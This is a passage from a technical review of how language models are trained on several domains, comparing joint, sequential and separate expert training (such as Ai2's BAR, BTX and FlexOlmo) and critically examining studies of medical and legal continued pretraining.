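The harm also depended on which domain came next, as we would expect from interference. When creative writing directly followed mathematics, the mathematics score ended at 67.2, slightly above the specialist's. However, the question stage was 2.5 times as long as that writing stage, which may explain part of the difference. Order mattered too, since a model trained on questions first and mathematics second scored 65.3 in mathematics and 63.0 on questions, close to both specialists. Ding and colleagues suggest that mathematics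 training barely affects the directions that matter for questions. A simpler explanation is that training on questions had raised the question score by less than 3 points, so there was little to lose.

### Repairing the damage

After the writing stage, another 135 training steps on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, with little change in the other domains. The four-domain average reached 66.4, the highest of the methods compared. A similar refresh on all four domains gave an average of 65.8, but it probably included only about a quarter as many mathematics problems. The quick recovery doesn't prove that the skill had survived, because the original mathematics stage had taken only 180 steps.

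A second repair, which needed no training, is better evidence. Ding and colleagues took the model after the question stage and reset some of its neurons to their values from before that stage. They chose neurons that were active in both domains, that the question stage had changed a lot, and whose changes opposed the earlier mathematics training. Resetting 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics score, whereas resetting a random 1.3% lowered it slightly. Resetting 9.8% of all units, including parts of the attention layers, recovered 57.4%. This lowered the question score by 0.13 points, whereas undoing the whole stage would have lowered it by 1.8. More than half of the lost skill was therefore still in the model, and a small part of the later changes was blocking it.

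The evidence that these particular neurons are responsible is weaker. The 20.4% corresponds to 1.35 points, all the results come from single training runs, and the researchers did not compare accuracy at 9.8% with that for randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by shared activity alone worked equally well if the researchers kept the same number in each layer, so the choice of layers may matter more than the choice of neurons. In a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the question stage lowered the mathematics score by only 0.6 points.

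### Joint training compared with separate training

Joint training lowered scores much less, or not at all, in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026). The study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The joint model beat the specialist for the domain on six of nine tests. It scored 81.2 against 77.7 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 60.7 against 59.1 on tool use. The main exception was coding, where it scored 63.2 against 65.0 on one version of the test and 56.6 against 58.9 on the other.

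The researchers also combined the five specialists into one model by distillation, in which a single student learns from the specialist for each domain. The joint model performed about as well as this student and needed only 58.3% of the computing time. When the researchers instead merged specialists with a similar total number of training steps, the joint model was clearly better, averaging 61.2 against 57.0 for the merged model.

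The joint model's advantage in mathematics is less general than the average suggests. Four of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 account for more than the whole net gain over the mathematics specialist, and the joint model did slightly worse on average across the other 26. According to the paper's text, joint training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on 3, but the paper's table of results gives 12, 9 and 9. Some of the differences are only one or two percentage points, well within chance for 64 attempts per problem.

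Joint training also seems to have damaged a skill that no reward measured. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The joint model's judgements scored 58.1 on average, against 83.3 before reinforcement learning and 81.0 for the distilled model. The tests were not identical, since each model judged its own reasoning, but the gap is large.

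Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, report the opposite result for accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following, separately or all together. The jointly trained model scored clearly lower than the separately trained models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and somewhat lower in code. In a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, joint training lowered the code score from 33.1% to 26.0%, but there was no version trained only on code, so we can't tell whether training on the other domains caused the drop. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which started from much lower scores, joint training improved all four domains.

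Cai and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B to compare both kinds of training with specialist models. The chat score is not a percentage, because it averages three tests and one of them is scored from −100 to 100.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 |

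Training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat score by 6.9 points, which is ordinary forgetting. When mathematics came first, the model learnt chat less well than a fresh model did and ended 9.6 points below the chat specialist. Cai and colleagues use the term "rigidity" for this reduced ability to learn the next domain. They attribute it to mathematics training making the model's answers less varied. If a model's answers to a question are all similar, their scores are similar too, and reinforcement learning has little difference in score to learn from.

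The best training order differed between models. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.1 on chat when it was trained on mathematics after chat, and 31.0 with the reverse order. Some of the forgetting involved answer format. In early experiments, a model rewarded only for correct mathematics lost much of its mathematics score during the chat stage, but the score remained stable when the reward also required a strict layout.

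### Gradient surgery

To reduce conflict in mixed training, Cai and colleagues used gradient surgery, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes another. If the cosine of *g* and *h* is negative, the method replaces *g* with

*g* − (*g* · *h*/|*h*|²) · *h*

and does the same for *h*. In the two-parameter example, the mathematics gradient (3, 4) conflicts with the chat gradient (0, −5). Surgery turns the first into (3, 0), which no longer pushes against chat, and the second into (2.4, −1.8). Training then uses their sum.

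Surgery on the whole model does not resolve local conflicts that cancel out in the total, and it lets a strong conflict in one block change the update everywhere else. Cai and colleagues therefore applied the formula to each attention or MLP block separately. In Qwen, this raised the chat score of mixed training from 38.0 to 50.6 and the mathematics score from 58.9 to 60.0. The average over all tests rose by 4.5 points in Qwen and 4.3 in Llama. Whole-model surgery achieved most of this gain, with averages only 0.7 points lower in Qwen and 0.1 in Llama.

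The conflict may also be less stable than it appears from these numbers. When the researchers added instruction following as a third domain, Qwen scored 49.3 on chat with ordinary mixed training, slightly above the chat specialist. The advantage of block-by-block surgery over ordinary mixing shrank to 0.4 points in Qwen but was still 5.3 points in Llama.

Lin and colleagues tested the same method on other models. It raised the average from 43.0% to 45.6% in the 30-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 35.1% to 32.7% in the 8-billion-parameter model. They argue that the gradients at a single moment are the wrong thing to measure. In a controlled test, they made one update on mathematics and then one on chat, and measured the damage to mathematics. The cosine predicted the damage poorly, both for the whole model and for separate blocks. They predicted it better by measuring how far the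 second update reversed the first one's changes to individual token probabilities. This measure's correlation with the damage was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.69, so the link may be weak.

Their own method gives one domain extra weight at each step. For tokens in that domain, it also adds a small penalty against raising probabilities that the previous step lowered. With this method, the average reached 48.2% in the larger model. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was 37.4%, hardly better than the 37.0% from ordinary joint training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. That penalty is much simpler, so developers could reasonably try it first.

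### Training in groups of similar domains

A compromise between mixing everything and training on one domain at a time is to train on small groups. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy over Discrepancy*, did this for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. For each pair of domains, they measured the difference *d* between the frequencies of their tokens. They also calculated a similarity *s* from the shared vocabulary and the average meaning of the texts. Their method looks for groups in which the total of

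*d* − *λ* · *s*

over all pairs is small, where *λ* sets the weight of similarity. It also counts the size of the parameter changes as a cost. The model then trains on one group after another, with strict limits on how far the parameters may move and a small set of extra parameters for each domain.

These are the results for LLaMA2-7B:

| Grouping | Summarising news | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
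| All domains in one stage | 41.2 | 63.1 |
| Two random groups | 41.7 | 63.9 |
| Two groups of similar domains | 42.2 | 64.8 |
| One domain per stage | 42.0 | 64.2 |

Grouping by similarity worked best, but random groups gave about half of the gain. The differences are small, the model dates from 2023, and the four "domains" are tasks such as judging sentiment and labelling topics. Similar wording is also an uncertain guide for reinforcement learning. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the worst damage occurred in the pair that shared the most active neurons, mathematics and questions.

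### Why the results disagree

Model size can't be the main reason the four reinforcement learning studies reached different conclusions, because three of them used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and their conclusions still differed. None of the four varied size while keeping the domains and training the same, so the effect of size is unknown.

The choice of domains probably matters more. Most of the domains in *To Mix or To Merge* involve reasoning towards an answer that a program can check, and none is open-ended chat. Both studies that found clear losses from joint training included chat, which rewards different habits. The model in *To Mix or To Merge* had also already learned from the 14 million examples how to respond in every domain, so reinforcement learning had less to change. Cai and colleagues started from models without such preparation.

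Training length may account for some of the apparent interference. In Ding and colleagues' joint run, each domain received about 260 steps of training. Their specialists received 525 steps for mathematics, 600 for code and 705 for questions, but only 120 for writing. The joint model did worse than the specialists in the first three domains and better in writing, as expected if the amount of training decided the result. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint model also had only a little over half as much coding practice as the coding specialist, but it did better in mathematics with less practice there too. Cai and colleagues gave each domain two passes through its data in both designs, so their mixed model's shortfall in chat is better evidence of interference. But that shortfall disappeared when they added a third domain, and repeated runs are needed to show which result is typical.

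All these studies test skills much more than stored facts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it, because the advantages are all zero when every answer to a question is wrong. A model that never produces a compound's melting point, for example, won't learn it this way. The graduate-level questions in Ding and colleagues' study come closest to testing specialised knowledge, and scores on them stayed between 60.5 and 63.3 whatever the training. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning in one domain doesn't erase knowledge of others, but little evidence about the interference between stored facts that Smith and colleagues describe. Cai and colleagues did include PopQA's factual questions, but in their main results they report the scores only as part of an average with two other tests, which could hide a loss of facts.

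## Separate experts joined into one model: Ai2's BAR

A developer can train a separate expert for each domain and join the experts afterwards, so that the domains don't conflict during training. Apple's sixteen copies stayed separate models, and a router chose one for each question. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that combines the experts into a single mixture-of-experts model. The team used BAR to add mathematics, code, tool use (calling outside programs) and safety to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that could already chat and follow instructions. These "domains" are mostly skills, so the results are weaker evidence about stored facts.

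### Two predecessors

BAR builds on BTX, which Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024). They continued pretraining three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. BTX places the feed-forward parts of the three copies and the original side by side as experts, and averages the remaining parameters. The joined model then trains on all the data for another 80 billion tokens, so that a router learns which two experts should process each token. The joined model averaged 47.9 on a range of benchmarks, against 44.5 for a single 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

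The last step of BTX requires all the data in one place. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for organisations that can't share their texts. Each organisation trains its expert alongside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward layers, called the anchor, and keeps all the other layers frozen too. Because every expert is trained to work with the same anchor, the experts work together without joint training. With four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, against 43.4 for combining the predictions of separate models as in Branch-Train-Merge. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5, but it used about twice the compute. When trained with the same compute as FlexOlmo, and so on half the data, it scored 46.3.

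### What each stage may change

In the first stage of BAR, each expert trains separately from the others, alongside a frozen anchor, as in FlexOlmo. The mathematics and code experts go through all three training steps, while the tool-use and safety experts go through only the second.

| Step | Training | Shared layers that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Continued pretraining on up to 50 billion tokens of domain text | None |
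| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating good answers | The embedding table and the output layer |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a program can check | All, including attention |

Mid-training mainly adds knowledge, which models store largely in the feed-forward layers, so the shared layers can stay frozen during this stage. Fine-tuning may introduce new tokens, such as those that mark a call to an outside program, and the model can't learn to read or produce them if the embedding table and the output layer are frozen. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 with these layers unfrozen but 20.3 with them frozen, close to the 19.6 of a model without tool-use training.

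When all the shared layers were frozen during reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward stayed flat, so the expert learnt nothing. Morrison and colleagues suggest that this kind of training changes broader behaviour, including what the model attends to, and that the feed-forward layers can't do this alone.

Freezing the anchor didn't protect the old skills by itself. When the mathematics expert was fine-tuned only on mathematics, its chat score fell from the original model's 48.9 to 15.7. Mixing in general fine-tuning data, a form of replay, kept the chat score at 40.9 and raised the mathematics score from 33.6 to 41.9.

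In the second stage, the researchers put the four experts and the anchor into one model and average the shared layers that have diverged. In the third, they freeze everything except the routers and train these on 5% of the fine-tuning data. The joined model scored within one point of each expert in that expert's domain. Averaging probably does little harm because the large changes from mid-training are in the feed-forward layers, which BAR keeps separate. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less. According to *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), its changes are so small that rounding to the usual 16-bit format can distort them.

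### A larger model against smaller ones

Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with six alternatives on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. They don't give BAR's total size, but it can be estimated from the published figures for FlexOlmo, which has the same basic design. FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters with eight experts, and uses 20 billion when four of them are active. Each expert therefore adds about 4.25 billion parameters to about 3 billion shared ones, so BAR, with five experts, should have about 24 billion in total. All five experts are active for every token.

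In the table, post-training means fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The overall score also includes knowledge, reasoning and tool use.

| Model | Active parameters | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7 billion | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 24 billion | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |
| BTX | 24 billion | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 93.9 |
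| One model, post-training rerun on everything | 7 billion | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 92.8 |
| One model, mid-training and post-training rerun | 7 billion | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 | 90.4 |
| One model, new domains in sequence | 7 billion | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 38.8 | 93.1 |
| Averaged models, no mid-training | 7 billion | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 42.6 | 78.5 |
| Averaged models, after mid-training | 7 billion | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 9.1 |

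BAR's lead over the model that scored 47.8 is not a fair measure of the benefit of separate training, because BAR had more than three times as many active parameters and its mathematics and code experts had gone through mid-training, which the other model had not. The single model that went through both stages scored 50.5, beating BAR overall with less than a third of the parameters.

Using fewer experts doesn't make the comparison more favourable to BAR. With four active experts (about 20 billion parameters), it still scored 48.2, but with two it scored 38.8. With one, which makes it the same size as the single models, it scored 31.1, no better than the original model. These low scores may be due more to the router than to the experts. Three active experts did worse than two, and adding the fourth raised the mathematics score from 19.5 to 55.1. Each expert had also trained only in combination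 with the anchor.

The fully retrained model's results are some evidence against interference between mathematics and code. The model matched the separate mathematics expert, which scored 55.8 before joining, and beat the separate code expert by 9 points. Training on the other domains may have helped it with code. Part of the lead may also come from mid-training, which could change all of the retrained model's layers but only the code expert's own feed-forward layers.

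Morrison and colleagues didn't jointly train a mixture-of-experts model of BAR's size, which would have shown the effect of separate training more clearly. Sukhbaatar and colleagues made this comparison for BTX. They made four identical copies of Llama-2's feed-forward layers and trained this mixture jointly on the same data as BTX. The jointly trained model averaged 46.3, against 47.9 for BTX. Most of the difference was in factual knowledge, where it scored 34.0 against BTX's 41.0. It was slightly better than BTX at mathematics and code.

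That joint model first trained only on the specialised data, with general text added later. A second joint model, trained with general text in the mixture throughout, scored 41.3 on knowledge and 47.3 overall, using similar compute and less than half as many tokens. The knowledge gap therefore probably came from the choice and order of the data, which suggests forgetting more than interference in joint training.

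### Does separate training protect safety?

Safety has no reinforcement learning data with answers a program can check, so in a single model, safety fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Morrison and colleagues argue that this later training erodes the safety behaviour. BAR avoids the problem because its safety expert never trains on the other domains.

The safety scores of the two retrained models, 92.8 and 90.4, are consistent with this but only slightly lower than BAR's 94.0. The report doesn't give their scores before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show the erosion directly. The average also combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. On TrustLLM, a test of harmful requests, BAR scored 96.0 and the model with only post-training rerun scored 86.0. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, BAR scored 88.0 and that model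 scored 98.8. The retrained model was thus less cautious in general.

### Replacing one expert at a time

BAR's main practical advantage is that a developer can improve one expert without retraining the rest. Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with one trained with newer data and reinforcement learning, and retrained the router. The joined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2. In both cases, no other category changed by more than 2 points.

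Suppose that training on one domain costs one unit. A developer who adds *n* domains one at a time, and retrains a single model on all the domains so far at each step, pays

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n* · (*n* + 1)/2

BAR trains each expert once, so *n* domains take about *n* units of training, plus a little for the router. Ten domains take about 10 units, compared with 55 if the developer retrains on all the domains so far each time one is added. The total for repeated retraining grows with the square of the number of domains, while BAR's grows in proportion to it. But a developer who adds all ten domains together also needs only about 10 units to train a single model. Each BAR expert takes somewhat more compute to train than an ordinary model of the same base size, because it trains with its anchor. Every new expert also increases the resources needed to run the joined model, and improving the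 anchor means retraining every expert.

Adding experts changed the model's performance in other areas. A model with a mathematics expert saw its average mathematics score fall only from 57.9 to 56.2 as code, tool use and safety experts were added. But that average combines a fall from 40.0 to 31.6 on MATH, which contains competition problems, with a rise from 75.8 to 80.8 on GSM8K, which contains simpler word problems. The complete model also scored 10 points lower on chat than the original, although the anchor still contained the original feed-forward layers. Training experts separately prevents them from changing each other's feed-forward layers, but they still affect each other through the router and the averaged layers.

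### Stitching, averaging and distilling

Another design, Branch-Train-Stitch (*BTS*; Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), keeps every expert intact as a complete model. It freezes the original model and its experts and trains only four small "stitch" layers that pass internal representations between them. With models of 2.7 billion parameters and experts in code, mathematics and other languages, the stitched model averaged 28.1, compared with 27.4 for a BTX model with all its experts active and 25.7 for simple averaging of the weights. The stitched model was also the largest of the three, with 11 billion active parameters against 7.2 billion for BTX.

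Averaging the weights is the cheapest way to join experts, since the result is no larger than one of them and needs no further training. Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, tried it on three public models that other groups had made from Llama-3-8B by continued pretraining on finance, mathematics and Japanese. Their most successful method, task arithmetic, adds up the changes that each expert's training made:

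*θ* = *θ_0* + *λ_1* · (*θ_1* − *θ_0*) + *λ_2* · (*θ_2* − *θ_0*)

Here *θ_0* stands for the parameters of the base model, *θ_1* and *θ_2* for those of the experts, and the weights *λ* set how much of each change to keep. On 18 financial tasks, the finance model alone scored 35.9, and merging it with the mathematics model raised this to 38.9. Adding the Japanese model lowered the score to 37.8. With two other merging methods, adding a third expert lowered the score much more, from 38.4 to 31.6 and from 33.8 to 24.9. The researchers chose the merging weights by their scores on these same tasks, so the gains may be somewhat too high.

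The losses from a third expert are a form of interference, but they don't show that joint training would cause the same harm, since these experts were trained separately. Ueda and colleagues also found that results often dropped sharply when the merged models had moved very far apart. This may explain why Ai2's averaged models scored only 6.5 after mid-training, which used a learning rate of 0.0009, as high as the one used to pretrain FlexOlmo's public model from scratch.

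Some developers now use distillation to combine experts without making the model larger. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the specialists start as copies of the student, the model that will combine their skills. The student then writes its own answers, and the specialist for each domain indicates which next tokens it rates as more likely. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), a student that only imitated the specialists' answers would get no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes. Solar Open 2 combines twelve specialists in this way.

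A related method uses the specialists to guide the student's own reinforcement learning. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), it averaged 58.8 on four reasoning tasks, 11.1 points higher than ordinary joint reinforcement learning. However, distillation loses some of BAR's ease of updating, because the student has to train again before it can benefit from a better specialist.

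## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

Continued pretraining of general models became routine in medicine. Soon after a company released a better open model, another group would train it further on biomedical papers and release a medical version, usually announced as an improvement. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these medical models with the general models they were built from. Newer models have long overtaken all of them, but the study still shows how easily such a comparison goes wrong.

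Each model answered up to 13 sets of medical multiple-choice questions, with three worked examples in the prompt. On average, a medical model did significantly better than its base model on 12.1% of the tests, tied on 49.8% and did significantly worse on 38.2%. In total, there were 11 wins, 44 ties and 34 losses. BioMistral-7B had six of the wins, and two other models together had 22 of the losses.

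### Three controls

The developers' own papers had reported more favourable results. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to ten models and examined how nine papers had tested the medical models they introduced. Six of the papers compared the model with its base model. Two partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, and none tested whether the differences could be due to chance.

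Comparing a medical model with any model other than the one it was built from mixes the effect of the medical text with the effect of a better or worse starting point. On one public leaderboard, the general Llama 3 8B scored higher than a medical model with 70 billion parameters built from the older Llama 2.

The choice of prompt can also change the result of a comparison. For each model separately, Jeong and colleagues tried 11 formats with 10 sets of worked examples and kept the best of the 110 combinations. On one test, the best format for the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B put the word "Question" between asterisks, while the best one for its base model put three hash signs in front of it, with identical instructions. Clinical-Camel won 54.5% of the comparisons and lost none when both models used the prompts chosen for it, but won none and lost 36.4% when each model used its own.

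To allow for chance, the researchers randomly redrew each test's questions 10,000 times, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculated the difference between the two models each time. They counted a win or loss only if the middle 95% of the differences lay entirely above or below zero.

An invented example shows how a gain can disappear under these controls. A medical model answers 66 of 100 exam questions correctly, and its developer reports a gain of 11 points over an older general model that got 55. The model it was actually built from gets 60 with the same prompt, which reduces the gain to 6 points. With a prompt of its own, the base model gets 63, and 3 points are left. Now suppose that the medical model alone was right on *b* = 12 of the *n* = 100 questions, and the base model alone on *c* = 9. The 95% interval for the difference is approximately

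(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 · √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

which is 3 ± 9 points. The true difference could be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 12, so the result is a tie.

In the 2024 study, the last two controls alone reversed the result. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the medical models won 70.5% of the comparisons if the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any difference as a win or a loss. With both controls in place, the medical models won 9.4%.

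Some of the 44 ties may be small real gains or losses that the tests had too few questions to detect. Nine of the 13 tests had only 100 to 310 questions, and in the invented example a gain of 3 points would become significant only with about 900.

### Lost knowledge or badly stated answers?

The models did worse on medical questions after training on medical papers, but two further experiments suggest that much of the loss was in how they answered. In one, the researchers allowed the models to reply only with the letter of an option. In the other, they used LoRA to fine-tune both models of each pair on practice questions for each test, so that both learnt the expected form of answer.

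| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, three examples | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Exam questions, three examples, letters only | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |
| Exam questions, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes, three examples, letters only | 33.3% | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

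On exam questions, more than half of the losses disappeared when the models could answer only with a letter. The clearest case is BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which scored below its base model on 12 of 13 tests with three examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored higher on three of the four tests that had enough practice questions, so it had evidently kept its medical knowledge and perhaps added some. However, the medical models' average gain after fine-tuning was only 1.6 points, and the two models made from the newer Llama 3 beat their base models less often than most of those made from Llama 2 or Mistral.

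The results on clinical notes are worse for the medical models, though the figure of 56.7% comes from only 30 comparisons on three tests, because the notes in the other tests were too long to fit into the prompt with examples. In the three tests, the models had to judge whether a statement follows from a patient's notes and work out what an abbreviation in them stands for. Doctors write notes in fragments, with jargon and grammatical errors, while most of the medical models had trained on published papers, which look quite different. Those papers were also mostly in PubMed, a database that common pretraining collections already include, so the base models had probably already trained on many of them.

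### Sounding expert before knowing more

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked how models changed during adaptation, which a comparison of finished models can't show. They trained eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages, saving 18 copies of each model along the way. The pages came from a corpus the group had introduced in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026). The models could already chat and follow instructions, so the researchers merged every saved copy with its original model to preserve those abilities.

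They measured knowledge with German versions of medical exam questions. To measure the quality of longer answers, they gave 216 medical requests to each copy and to the original model, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was better. They then fitted this curve to each model's scores:

*y* = *y_0* + (*A* − *y_0*) · (1 − e^(−*x*/*τ*))

Here *x* is the number of training tokens, *y_0* is the starting score, *A* is the level at which the score settles, and *τ* sets how quickly it gets there. The score has made 90% of its gain when e^(−*x*/*τ*) = 0.1, which is at *x* = *τ* · ln 10, or about 2.3 · *τ*.

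For the median model, judged quality reached this point after 1.7 billion tokens and exam accuracy after 3.5 billion. The gap is smaller than it looks, because on a curve that reaches 90% of the total gain at 3.5 billion tokens, a model has made about two thirds of the gain by 1.7 billion.

The evidence for the gap is also weak. Two of the eight exam curves were too flat or noisy to fit. In five of the other six models, judged quality settled first, and the difference had a *p*-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With so few models, the standard two-sided test could not have given a value below 0.03 even if all six had agreed. Doll and colleagues therefore describe the result as a consistent tendency and don't claim a precise ratio.

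Other measurements support this. In GPT-5-mini's ratings of the answers, helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factual accuracy kept rising and closely followed the exam scores. The researchers also counted how often each token occurred in the answers, which needs no judge. For the median of the five models with a usable curve, 90% of the shift away from the original model's token frequencies had occurred by 1.9 billion training tokens.

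The likely reason is that the training text contains far more examples of medical style than of any single fact. Nearly every sentence on a German medical page is an example of the style, while a particular drug dose may appear on only a few pages. A model can therefore learn the vocabulary and tone after a small part of the training, and a judge that rewards them will rate its answers higher. A developer who stops training when the judged scores level off may get a model that has learned less medicine than its answers suggest.

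The medical models showed less improvement on HealthBench, in which doctors wrote the criteria for marking answers in medical conversations. On 180 German conversations, most of them machine-translated, only two of the eight models scored higher than their original versions. These two also had the clearest gains on exam questions.

Merging hid a good deal of forgetting. Before merging, the average general score had fallen in four of the eight models, and Qwen3 4B's score on German school mathematics had dropped from 71.2 to 57.9. After merging, that mathematics score was 72.2, and all eight models were at least as good as the originals on average. Qwen2.5 7B's score on the same test rose from 48.0 to 65.7, although medical web pages teach little arithmetic. More practice with German, or the merging itself, may explain this rise and some of the gain in medicine. A control model trained on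 general German text would have helped to settle this.

### Law and accounting in Portuguese

Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web pages. They trained one copy of each model for a single pass through all 58 billion tokens. They trained three others for seven passes through a selection of 8.4 billion tokens about law, medicine or accounting, so all four copies had the same training compute.

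Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested the models on recent Brazilian professional exams, such as the bar exam. They measured each model's perplexity on the letter of the correct option instead of counting correct answers.

At every size and in all three fields, the specialised model had lower perplexity on exams in its field than the general model trained on everything. The general model did better on exams in other subjects, so the pages selected for the specialised model were not simply of higher quality. The gains in medicine and accounting are more surprising than the gain in law, because the collection had few pages on those two subjects and the researchers had to accept many that were only loosely related.

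In law, specialisation mattered more in the larger model. The researchers had expected it to matter less, because larger models have room for both general and specialised knowledge. The specialised copy reached its lowest perplexity with 1.6 times less compute than the general one at 1.5 billion parameters, and with 4.3 times less at 14 billion. The larger model got there in 12.6 billion tokens, compared with 33.6 billion for the smaller one, and it forgot less English because it trained for less time. However, the researchers picked each model's best saved copy by its score on the exams themselves, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic. Lower perplexity also doesn't show how many more legal questions the model would answer correctly.

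Training an earlier Brazilian model on legal text made it worse in other subjects. In *Juru* (2024), accuracy on law exams peaked at 72.0% after 3.78 billion tokens of legal text, while scores in other subjects fell from 68.8%.

### The case against continued pretraining in law

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, had less success with Taiwanese law. They started from TAIDE, a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been trained on 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They trained it on more than 100 billion further tokens, mainly Taiwanese and German legal documents, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions.

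| Model | Bar exam questions | Legal journal questions | Court discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIDE | 24.9% | 33.5% | 51.4% |
| TAIDE with legal training | 28.6% | 33.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.8% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.9% | 43.8% | 49.4% |

The gain of 3.6 points on 662 bar exam questions is probably within the range of chance, and guessing would give 25%. The general Llama 3 model did much better without any legal training. The doubt about continued pretraining in the paper's title is reasonable, but the experiment can't settle it. Llama 3 8B Instruct had been trained extensively to answer questions, which TAIDE had not, and the researchers did not test a TAIDE model fine-tuned on the same questions but not trained on the legal documents. The adapted model may have learnt some law but been unable to use it in a multiple-choice test.

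TAIDE's essays support this. GPT-4o gave them an average score of 77.6, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 80.9 and well above the general Llama model's 68.3, although there were only 40 questions. TAIDE may contain more legal knowledge than its near-chance score on the bar exam suggests, or GPT-4o may have given it higher marks for its writing style.

*SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) compares a larger legal model with and without continued pretraining on legal text, keeping the later fine-tuning the same. Continued pretraining improved the results by about 7%, with similar gains in all five categories of the test.

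### When the specialist stops following instructions

Continued pretraining on ordinary documents doesn't train a model to follow instructions, so an instruction-tuned model can lose that ability. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) call this a known problem and try to avoid it by turning the domain text into instructions with responses.

Medical models can lose much of their general ability. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), the clinical model GatorTronLlama averages 0.69 on medical tests, beating Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but scores only 0.22 on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a limit on length. When the researchers merged the two models, the medical score rose with the general model's weight, peaked at a weight of about 0.4 to 0.6, and then declined. In *A Modular Approach for Clinical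 SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025), small clinical models also got worse at handling long texts and other languages, and merging them with the original model reduced these losses.

Zou (2026), in *When Domain Pretraining Interferes with Instruction Alignment*, describes the same conflict in a 14-billion-parameter model. Zou trained one LoRA adapter on medical text and another on medical questions with answers, then combined them in a weighted sum. The main results measure how many words and phrases the merged model's answers share with reference answers. This is a poor test of whether the model follows instructions, so the study is better evidence that developers encounter the conflict than of how serious it is.

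### A medical specialist against a frontier model

A hospital choosing a medical model may care less about whether it beats its base model than whether it beats the best general model available. Chen, Xie and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *HuatuoGPT-3* that their open medical model with 27 billion parameters scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a fairly small specialist model can still beat a frontier model on a medical test.

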